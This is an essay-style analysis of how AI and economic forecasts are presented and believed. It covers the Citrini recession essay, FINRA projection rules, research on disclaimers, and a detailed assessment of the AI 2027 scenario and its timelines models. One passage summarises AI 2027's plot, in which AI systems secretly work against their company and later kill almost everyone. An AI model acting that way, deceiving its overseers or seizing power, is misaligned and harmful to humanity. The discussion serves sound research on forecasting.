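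The second of Lichtenberg's articles describes a rebuttal by Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Flight pointed out that online job adverts for software engineers were up 11% on the year before and that daily use of AI at work was stable. These figures are evidence that a collapse had not already begun, but they don't help much in predicting 2028. His stronger argument was that replacing office workers on that scale would take far more computing power, which would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks.

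Flight also argued that the story doesn't make economic sense. When AI lowers costs, prices fall and people can afford more, while the owners of AI spend or invest their profits. Total demand would collapse only if workers lost their income and the owners neither spent nor invested theirs. Krugman made a similar point in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He thought AI could cause a recession only if the losers were so deep in debt that they cut their spending by much more than the winners raised theirs, and he saw no evidence of that.

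These objections apply more to the story's ending than to its beginning. Krugman thought Citrini might be right about how badly AI would disrupt some businesses. A reader could therefore learn something about delivery apps from the essay and still be wrong to expect 10.2% unemployment.

### Did the essay move the market?

On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones index fell about 800 points, a little under 2%. Krugman thought the essay may have played a role. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's dip may have been the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

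Investors had plenty of other news to react to. The Supreme Court had just ruled most of President Trump's tariffs illegal, and he had responded with steep new ones. The European Union had suspended work on its trade deal with the United States. Investors also feared an American attack on Iran. Software companies' shares had already lost about $2 trillion in value in the preceding weeks, after new features of Anthropic's AI model Claude seemed to threaten their business. Investors who were already nervous about AI may have sold on Monday without reading Citrini.

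Economists often test such claims with an *event study*, which compares a share's return with the return it would normally have had given the market's move that day. If a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, it should fall by about 1.2% when the market falls by 1%. A fall of 6% would then leave about 4.8 percentage points that the market's move doesn't explain. One could check whether companies the essay discussed, such as the food delivery firm DoorDash, fell further than similar companies it left out. Krugman and Lichtenberg don't offer a test like this. Such a test would be hard to do well because the essay came out on a Sunday, and Monday's opening prices reflected the whole weekend's news.

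A plainly written note making the same argument about delivery apps might have hurt DoorDash just as much, so even a clear result wouldn't show that the storytelling was responsible.

The fall also implies a smaller change in belief than the headlines suggest. If the essay alone caused a 1.5% fall, and investors thought they would lose 38% in the scenario, they would only have had to raise its probability by about 4 percentage points (1.5 / 38 ≈ 0.04). This estimate is rough because the 38% is measured from a future peak, so the loss from February's prices could be smaller and the change in belief larger. Some investors may also have sold only because they expected others to.

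A rise of 4 points might be too much if Flight and Krugman are right about the economics, but it isn't a panic. There was also little risk that day of the essay causing the recession it described. Goldman Sachs estimated that a 10% fall in share prices lasting until the middle of the year would take about half a point off American growth. If smaller falls have proportionate effects, a 2% fall would take off about a tenth of a point.

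Krugman compared Citrini's essay with Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as breaking news. The programme included occasional reminders that it was a drama, but Krugman says thousands of people panicked anyway because the Depression and the approach of war had them on edge. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. The press may have similarly exaggerated the essay's effect on share prices.

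Whatever its effect on prices, the essay went viral, and a major trading firm published a detailed rebuttal within days, although the essay contained no news, as Krugman noted. People treated its scenario as a forecast even though it had no sliders or custom-built website and carried a disclaimer in its first few lines. This is one case with no comparison group, so the reaction might have been stronger without the disclaimer. But it fits Melanie Green and Timothy Brock's finding that a story changed readers' beliefs about as much whether they read it as fact or as fiction.

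Citrini's reputation may also have mattered. Citrini had become the most popular finance newsletter on Substack after spotting early investment opportunities in AI and weight-loss drugs. That record gave readers some reason to take it seriously, but more on which stocks to buy than on the future of the economy as a whole.

### Rules for projections

Stockbrokers have more to gain than most forecasters from optimistic forecasts, and American regulators have long restricted what brokers can show. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, has a general rule that their communications "may not predict or project performance". The rule also bans any "exaggerated or unwarranted claim, opinion or forecast". The concern is that projections can be misleading or "overly persuasive", particularly for ordinary investors, according to Mondaq's *Saw this coming FINRA proposes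 rule change to permit projected performance*.

There is an exception for interactive tools. FINRA's *2214. Requirements for the Use of Investment Analysis Tools* covers tools that produce "simulations and statistical analyses" of how likely various investment outcomes are. A broker who offers one must:

- describe its method, its limitations and its key assumptions
- explain that results may vary with each use and over time
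- say which investments it considers, how it selects them and whether it favours any
- display a set warning that the results are "hypothetical in nature", don't reflect actual investment results and are "not guarantees of future results".

All of this must be clear, prominent and in writing. FINRA can ask to inspect a tool and can require the broker to change it or stop offering it.

So a broker can't tell the public that a fund will return 7% a year, but can offer a simulator that shows a range of returns and their probabilities. This is partly reasonable, because a simulator can show the bad outcomes too. The risk tool that Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley tested gave people more accurate beliefs as well as more confidence. But their tool used the right probabilities, whereas Rule 2214 requires brokers only to disclose their assumptions, not to show that those assumptions have produced accurate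 forecasts.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, has a separate marketing rule for investment advisers. It restricts "hypothetical performance", which, according to Mondaq's *Take two FINRA revisits proposal to align Rule 2210*, includes results from model portfolios as well as projections and targets. Advisers can use such figures only if they have procedures to make sure the figures are relevant to the audience's likely finances and goals, and if they give the audience enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations. In practice, this keeps hypothetical results out of advertising aimed at the general public. The rule treats interactive tools separately, with conditions much like FINRA's.

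FINRA wants to bring its rule closer to the SEC's. In February, an SEC notice (2026) set out FINRA's proposal to let brokers show projections and target returns under certain conditions. Brokers would have to explain the risks of relying on a projection, including why it might be wrong, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026). They still couldn't put projections in material for a mass retail audience. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Amends Its Proposal to Allow Projected Performance in Communications* (2026) reports that a revised version, open for comment until 28 July, would also require firms to record where each projection came from.

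Restricting who can see a projection may do more than any of the warnings. FINRA's rules control the audience as well as the small print, on the assumption that the same projection can inform a professional and mislead a beginner. Public forecasts have no similar restriction, since FINRA's rules apply to brokers, and anyone could read Citrini's essay.

### Do the warnings work?

The standard warnings may do very little. In 2010 Molly Mercer, Alan Palmiter and Ahmed Taha tested the warning that past performance doesn't guarantee future results, which appears in American mutual fund adverts. People who saw it were just as willing to invest in the fund, and expected returns just as high, as people who saw the advert without it. A blunter warning, that high returns generally don't last, worked much better.

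Almost everyone knows that nothing guarantees future results, so the standard warning gives readers no reason to change their estimate. Readers can learn from the blunter warning whether to raise or lower it.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt the people they advised had been warned. Those people discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. This is a reason for caution about Rule 2214's requirement that brokers say whether a tool favours investments that earn them money.

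Neither experiment tested a forecasting tool, so they don't show whether Rule 2214's warning works. But the rule's wording is closer to the mutual fund warning that failed than to the one that succeeded. An investor told that a simulator's 80% chance of a comfortable retirement is "hypothetical" still doesn't know whether to treat it as 75% or 40%. It would help her to know how often people retired comfortably after the tool estimated their chance at 80%, but the rule doesn't require brokers to publish that.

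## Was AI 2027 believed more than the evidence warranted?

*AI 2027* reached far more people than most technical forecasts do. Almost a million people visited the website in its first few weeks, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Eli Lifland, a co-author, told the AXRP podcast that the size of the reception was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In early 2027 its AI systems are close to doing all of its programming, and China steals the best of them. The systems speed up AI research, including work on their own successors, and by December they are far better than people at every cognitive task. When staff find signs that the AI is working against them, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending the company carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone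 with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and humanity survives.

On the AI 2027 website, a panel of figures beside the text changes as the reader scrolls. In their launch post, Kokotajlo and colleagues recommended the website over a plain copy of the text partly for this "sliding dashboard". One chart compares the computing power behind two real AI models, GPT-3 and GPT-4, with that behind the fictional Agent-1, which has 200 times as much as GPT-4. Five research supplements cover computing power, security, the AI's goals, when AI will automate coding, and how quickly superintelligence will follow. Kokotajlo and colleagues also mention about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people. In a box that readers have to open, they admit that they have set themselves "an impossible task".

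AI 2027 has two endings, and its authors thought the race ending more likely. Lifland told AXRP that they added the other ending partly because a single one might have made them look too confident. But both endings share the same story until late 2027, so they show uncertainty about the outcome and almost none about its timing.

### The most likely year

The year in the title was the authors' *mode*, the year they thought AI was most likely to surpass people. Their *medians*, the dates by which they thought this had a 50% chance of happening, were later. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2028 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Lifland's was 2031. The authors define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

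Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Her single most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. She gives a 72% chance that AGI will arrive after 2027.

A story that includes only the most likely events can move faster than its authors expect the world to, partly because it leaves out delays that are individually unlikely. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of three possible causes of delay: a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. The story would include none of them, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

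On launch day, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the text, disclosed in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had about an 80% chance of going more slowly. The authors kept the 2027 date because it was still the year Kokotajlo considered most likely and "because it would be annoying to change". They also accepted an even $100 bet that AI would reach their milestone for superhuman coding by the end of 2028, which is roughly consistent with a 2028 median.

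On the website, the distinction was in a footnote. The authors added a paragraph about it to the foreword on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

A reader who concluded that AGI would probably arrive by the end of 2027 was more confident than any of the authors. Unless she had evidence they lacked, she believed the forecast too much, whatever happens in 2027. This test doesn't require knowing the right probability.

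Some journalists made mistakes of this kind. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that articles in The Guardian, The Independent and other outlets had compared the old mode, 2027, with new medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to around 2030, but measuring from the year in the title made the delay look a year longer. Several articles also treated the default output of the project's new interactive model as Kokotajlo's view, although a label beside the graph attributed it to Lifland. The project later changed the default.

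### Could the model bear the weight?

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of AI 2027's supplement on when AI would automate coding. Titotal thought people took the project more seriously than its modelling deserved because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous.

Part of the supplement extrapolates AI's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in about 4.5 months. In one version, to which the forecasters gave a weight of roughly 40%, each doubling then takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

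4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

Under this formula, the total time can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings are needed. Going from 15 minutes to about six weeks of work takes 10 doublings, or 29 months. If AI started with a horizon of 15 billionths of a second, which is 60 billion times shorter, it would need about 46 doublings, but the formula would add only about 15 months. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be more than 13 years.

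Another critic, Peter Johnson, pointed out that on this curve even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the curve was a "quick-and-dirty" approximation that nobody should apply to a sloth, and that they relied more on a second model with less of this problem. The first part of the reply is fair, since a formula can work well over a limited range. But the 10% strongly affects the answer, and the original model treated it as exact while varying other inputs. Readers who saw a wide spread of simulated dates could easily have thought it covered all the main uncertainties.

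The AI 2027 team made matters worse by sharing a graph online that showed faster progress than the central path of the model it was supposed to illustrate. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) acknowledges that the graph contained an error, and estimates that real time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the central path but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph.

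The site's layout could also mislead people about how the authors wrote the story, because a narrative with research supplements behind it looks like the output of that research. Lifland told AXRP that some parts did come from the research. The authors took the computing figures almost directly from an early version of the computing supplement, and they chose the AI's goals from a list of hypotheses, though they gave the chosen one only about a 10% or 20% chance. The supplements on coding and superintelligence came later and mainly explained the authors' reasoning. By then, moving the story's events by a year would have taken a lot of work.

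Lifland has estimated that the model for when AI would automate coding took about 5% as much effort as the story, and that hardly any of the story's reviewers looked at it. Someone who read about feedback from over 100 people could reasonably have assumed that the feedback covered the model too. The bar exam experiment on "trust junk" showed the same risk, although AI 2027's supplements are much more relevant than that experiment's histograms.

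Other critics argued that disclaimers couldn't fix this. One blogger thought the site had enough disclaimers but said its precise numbers, citations and serious typography contradicted them. On this view, readers who see how much work went into the forecast will assume it is more than a guess.

The evidence for the story's second half is even thinner. AI 2027 estimated that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help and about one year with it. The software developer Steve Newman objected that this requires nearly every part of AI research to speed up enormously, since one slow step would hold back the rest. If 1% of the work can't speed up at all, research can't go more than 100 times faster. In reply, Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed the argument that AI better than the best researchers could do every task those researchers do, leaving a shortage of computing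 power as the main possible bottleneck. Neither side could test its view on data, because no such speedup had happened before.

### How the authors replied

The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised to fix most of them. They still thought superhuman coding by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility. They argued that any forecast of AGI requires guesswork because the data can't settle the question, and that nobody had published a better model.

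Even the best available model can deserve little confidence. Kokotajlo's forecasting record was a better argument for AI 2027. In an August 2021 essay, he correctly predicted step-by-step reasoning by AI models, American restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, but wrongly expected a rise in AI propaganda. His successes were a reason to take his judgement seriously, with or without the model. On that basis, readers should have treated the forecast as well-informed opinion, which is weaker support than a tested model would give.

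Lifland conceded that the authors probably should have made their uncertainty about timing clearer at launch, or taken the time to move the story to a later year. He also thought the supplements on timing needed a more prominent statement that they relied on guesswork. He had hesitated to add one in case people dismissed the forecasts as useless. He explained that the authors had expected far fewer readers and had spent much of their effort on attracting more.

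Writers who focus on finding an audience, and who worry that a caveat will put people off, are likely to produce something more convincing than their evidence, though none of this suggests bad faith. Lifland thought many people took the forecast too seriously and many others didn't take it seriously enough.

AI 2027's story format put some people off. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, the interviewer told Kokotajlo that it felt like science fiction to many readers, and in places to her, and asked why they should trust it. Kokotajlo agreed that a fully detailed story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, but thought the story was valuable anyway.

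In December 2025 the authors replaced the model with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. Such a large change supports titotal's view that the first model was fragile. But Kokotajlo's own median for AGI moved by only about two years between April 2025 and January 2026, which fits the authors' account that their beliefs didn't depend heavily on the model.

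### How the scenario has done so far

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the story predicted. In July they raised the figure to about 75% as more data came in. The table shows some of the 2025 results.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
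| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The 65% depends on the authors' decision to group related predictions into categories before combining the results. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors also graded themselves, although they published a spreadsheet of the predictions and results so others could check.

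If events moved at 65% of the pace in AI 2027, those the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the actual pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

The AI 2027 team's own median dates for AGI moved back and forth, as the table shows. The figures come from the AI Futures Project and from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

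| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Koehler's research on imagining outcomes suggests that writing a scenario could make its authors more confident in it. Lifland's median forecast moved earlier by seven years while he worked on the story. He attributes this to early results from the model, higher benchmark scores than he expected, and time spent around people who expected AGI soon. Kokotajlo's median moved later by one year over the same period. These shifts are weak evidence about the effect of writing, because they come from only two people, who were also learning about AI as they wrote.

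FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* describes a similar swing in forecasts of superhuman coding. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the supplements, had forecast a later date than AI 2027's authors. The authors moved towards that date during 2025, but Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" in early 2026.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in AI 2027. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give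 a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Being five months ahead on this measure doesn't contradict the 70% to 90% figure, which covers many measures, including benchmark scores and revenue. The acceleration matters more to the story because it drives everything that follows, but it is also harder to measure. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times.

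### Was a fast forecast reasonable in 2025?

Most other forecasters expected slower progress than *AI 2027* predicted, and most of them were less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

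Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

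Forecasters sometimes overestimated AI progress, too. In one survey, they expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of such overestimates. Todd's ranking of *AI 2027* also relies partly on the authors' own estimate of their pace.

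This record is good evidence about whose judgement to trust now. Suppose a reader in April 2025 gave the story's general picture a 20% chance. Suppose also that progress as fast as we have seen had a 60% chance if the picture was right and a 15% chance if it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is 4, so seeing that progress should raise her probability from 20% to 50%. But if the site had persuaded her to give the picture a 50% chance in April 2025, the later evidence wouldn't make that earlier belief warranted, because she didn't have that evidence yet.

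Slower forecasts could also have been reasonable. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last or progress would return to its older, slower trend. His own forecasts were often about halfway between the two trends, which was a sensible response to the evidence even though the faster trend continued.

The authors' model supports the same conclusion. Less than three months before the November update, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times by November. If well-informed people with a detailed model thought this so unlikely in August 2026, readers in April 2025 can't have had good reason to be confident of it. The story has been more accurate than the two models the authors built to explain or replace it. The first predicted progress that they later judged too fast, and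 the second now looks too slow. This is some evidence for Kokotajlo's intuition, but not for the charts and appendices.

The predictions also depend on one another. If AI improves faster than expected, revenue, coding scores and time horizons all tend to rise together, so twenty successful predictions might amount to only a few independent pieces of evidence. The most important part of the story begins in 2027, so nobody can check it yet.

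Still, Todd's comparison makes it harder to argue that *AI 2027* left the public believing too much overall. Many readers' initial expectations were probably too low, even given the evidence at the time. A vivid story could have corrected their under-reaction, as a well-designed chart sometimes does. A reader could also have ended up with a reasonable probability for AGI by 2030 but far too high a probability for 2027. We can't tell how common either result was without measuring what readers believed.

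### Evidence from readers

Nobody appears to have published a randomized test of *AI 2027*. To isolate the effect of its presentation, researchers could give one group the website and another a plain report with the same claims, arguments and probabilities, then ask both groups how likely AGI is by several dates. The closest experiments made different comparisons. UC Merced's randomized survey varied the predicted arrival date of job-threatening AI and found little effect on alarm, but everyone who got a date read a short vignette, so the survey did not compare a narrative with a plain report.

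In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson compared a story with other kinds of writing about AI risk. He randomly assigned 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, to read one of four short texts. They then rated how the text had changed their concern, from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned).

| Text | Average change in concern | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|
| A story about gradually losing control of AI | 1.88 | 4 min 11 s |
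| Experts' warnings | 1.52 | 1 min 37 s |
| An analogy about superintelligence | 1.36 | 3 min 11 s |
| An explanation of how AI could pursue goals too literally | 1.24 | 3 min 5 s |

The story ranked first, but the differences between the texts weren't statistically significant (p = 0.18). The texts also made different arguments, so the story's content could have mattered more than its form. There was no control group that read an unrelated text, and people who have just read a warning may say it worried them only because they think they should. Wilson also didn't ask anyone for a probability.

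*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment on whether imagining a scenario changes people's forecasts. It had 42 participants from a LessWrong Telegram channel. About half first imagined being the American president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. Imagining the crisis may have made cooperation seem more likely, so a scenario could affect forecasts in ways other than making its own plot more believable. With about 20 people in each group, the evidence for any effect is weak.

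The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares measured how people's probability estimates changed just after they heard a case for AI risk, though they heard it from a speaker, not a website. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

The newcomers, whose estimates of the risk rose most, also gained the most confidence. Their confidence rose by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for all 89 attendees who answered both surveys. Before the event, people's estimates didn't vary detectably with how much they knew. Afterwards, those who knew less tended to give higher estimates.

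There was no control group, so the higher estimates could reflect learning, persuasion or pressure to agree with the speaker. The rise in confidence is a little more worrying, since an introduction to a disputed subject should often make people less sure. Attendees were also self-selected, having chosen to come to a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event had no scrolling dashboard or month-by-month story, so we can't learn from it what those features add.

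### The model website and AI 2040

The AI Futures Model website shows much more uncertainty than a single story like *AI 2027* could. It gives each forecaster's full probability distribution, and visitors can compare these and enter their own assumptions. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that AI would automate coding by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070.

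The authors also published a much simpler model, in which it is easier to see where the dates come from. It starts with how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate was a factor of 2, so the gain over working without AI is 2 − 1 = 1. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and that coding would be fully automated at a factor of 20, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

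| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Coding automated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

Both alternatives come from evidence the forecasters discuss. They derived the 3.5 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound because of a METR study. A reader who tries all three learns that the forecast date depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows well, which should make her less confident in any one date.

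The full model also lets visitors choose how to estimate when AI will automate coding: from time horizons, from the speed-up of programmers or from AI companies' revenue. Visitors can therefore change the kind of evidence used as well as individual numbers. The authors were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. But the methods share the rest of the model, so they can all be wrong together, and the November surprise suggests that they were.

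The AI Futures Project labeled its next scenario, *AI 2040*, more clearly than *AI 2027*, calling it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction" and saying that it is not the project's best guess about the future. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, AI research becomes public, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040.

They do, however, predict that the consequences they describe would follow if governments adopted the plan, so this part of *AI 2040* is a projection. A reader who thinks the plan has a 5% chance of adoption, and would then have a 60% chance of working as described, should give the whole story a 3% chance. The label makes the chance of adoption hard to overlook, but the authors' description for search engines and link previews begins "A detailed forecast and recommendation". The year in the title *AI 2027* is when the authors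 thought superhuman AI was most likely to arrive, while the year in *AI 2040* is when they would like superintelligence to arrive if governments follow their plan.

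## How should authors of AI scenarios present uncertainty?

Many readers read the year in the title of *AI 2027* as a confident prediction, and better labels could have prevented some of that confusion. Some ways of labelling a scenario are supported by experiments, others by experience, and a few only by reasoning.

Authors first have to decide whether they want to inform readers or persuade them. In 2020 Michael Blastland, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues published five rules for communicators who want to inform:

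- Inform, don't persuade.
- Offer balance, but not false balance. Give both sides while making clear where the weight of evidence lies.
- Disclose uncertainties.
- State the quality of the evidence.
- Inoculate against misinformation by correcting likely misunderstandings in advance.

The last rule would have helped *AI 2027* most. The scenario could have opened with "we don't think this will probably happen by the end of 2027", instead of adding that to the foreword months later.

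Some communicators worry that this much candour reduces trust. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* by rewriting official British texts to follow all five rules. On Covid vaccines, 1,959 people trusted the persuasive and balanced versions about equally (5.28 and 5.39 out of 7). On a new nuclear power station, 1,034 people trusted the balanced version slightly more (4.92 against 4.70). In both experiments, the balanced version's advantage in trust was largest among people who started out sceptical. That should encourage people who write AI scenarios, since many of their readers are sceptical, though neither text was a forecast or a story.

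The rules are general, so authors need more specific practices to apply them.

| Practice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Print the probability of the headline claim beside the title | Experiments on numbers and words; reasoning for the position |
| Give the story's details a separate probability | Reasoning, plus experiments showing that people confuse the two |
| Give the median and a range as well as the mode | Reasoning, experience with *AI 2027* and experiments on intervals |
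| Publish several scenarios with different dates and causes | Experience, with mixed experimental evidence |
| Give conditional probabilities at branches | Reasoning alone |
| Mark which passages come from a model and which are invented | Mostly reasoning; one related pair of experiments |
| Keep a dated record of revisions and grades | Experience |
| Test what readers think the authors believe | Experience elsewhere, using a method from experiments |

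### Numbers beside the title

A scenario's title could include a probability, such as "AI that can do any remote job by the end of 2029: 29%". Readers assign their own numbers to phrases like "unlikely" or "a real possibility", which many authors prefer because a number can look more precise than their knowledge.

The IPCC gives its likelihood words official meanings, and the psychologist David Budescu has spent years testing whether readers interpret them that way. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had 223 people read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some saw only the likelihood word, some could also open a table of official meanings, and others saw a numerical range beside the word. The results table combines the first two groups because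 their answers were similar.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Median answer without a number beside it | Median answer with a number beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

People generally read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A quarter of them thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. An author who calls a fast scenario "very unlikely" could therefore leave readers thinking it is far more probable than the author does. Giving the numerical range in the same sentence reduces the problem, but the typical reader still overestimated the probability meant by "very unlikely".

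*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the probability phrases as less extreme than intended, and putting the numbers beside the words helped. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for Europe's food safety regulator, notes that researchers consistently criticize using words alone to express uncertainty.

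Numerical probabilities should appear in the text, where readers will see them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and measured how far their interpretations of the probability words overlapped with the official ranges. The overlap averaged 32% with no numbers and 66% with numbers in brackets. It was 39% when people had to click a link to a table to see the numbers, and 40% when they had to hover over the word. About half of the people in those two groups never looked, although the instructions pointed out the feature.

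Scenario websites often put their caveats in footnotes and in boxes that readers must open, which is a problem. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends both to show which parts of a story are uncertain. They are useful to readers who want details, but the probability that the title's claim is true shouldn't be in either.

"Unlikely" can also suggest that experts disagree, which is another reason to give a number. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, participants took "unlikely" and "there is a small possibility" to mean similar probabilities, about 24% and 19%. Yet 48% thought a scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". In another experiment, people inferred more agreement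 among scientists from "10–33% probability" than from "unlikely".

The event needs a clear definition too. Participants in Budescu and colleagues' study took "likely" to mean a higher probability when it described a vague event (the most extreme hot nights and days) than when it described a precise rise in sea level. Other differences between the sentences might explain this, but vague definitions are still a problem for AI forecasts, because two readers can agree on a 29% chance of "AGI" and expect completely different things.

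### The story and its headline

The 29% belongs to the headline event, which could happen in many ways. The story describes only one of them, so it needs its own, lower number. An author might write:

- AI that can do any remote job by the end of 2029: 29%
- the same, mainly because AI speeds up its own development: 15%
- the specific thefts, votes and company decisions in this story: far below 1%.

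Without the second and third lines, some readers may think the whole story has a 29% chance, while others may dismiss the headline forecast because the story is absurdly specific. The difference also matters after publication, because a critic who shows that a particular vote would never happen gives little reason to change the 29%.

For the last line, "we expect most of the details to be wrong" is enough without a calculation, because nobody can usefully estimate the chance that a story with hundreds of details will come true.

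### Mode, median and range

Forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone usually have a long tail of late dates, because the milestone can't arrive before today but could take decades. The most likely date therefore comes well before the median.

Suppose a forecaster publishes at the start of 2027 and thinks the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, a common skewed curve, with a median of 5 years and a spread (σ) of 0.9. The mode is

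5 × e^(−0.9²) ≈ 2.2 years,

which is early 2029.

| Summary | Date | Chance the milestone has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | Mid-2028 | 10% |
| Mode | Early 2029 | 18% |
| Median | Start of 2032 | 50% |
| Mean | Mid-2034 | 67% |
| 90th percentile | Late 2042 | 90% |

This forecaster could honestly call her scenario "AI 2029", because no other calendar year is more likely. But she gives the milestone only a 13% chance of arriving in 2029 and a 71% chance of arriving later. A subtitle could state this uncertainty: "Our most likely year is 2029. We think there's a 50% chance it happens by the start of 2032 and an 80% chance it happens between mid-2028 and late 2042."

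The mean is less useful because it doesn't exist if she thinks there is any chance that the milestone never arrives. A 10% chance of "never" would move the median only from the start of 2032 to about September 2032.

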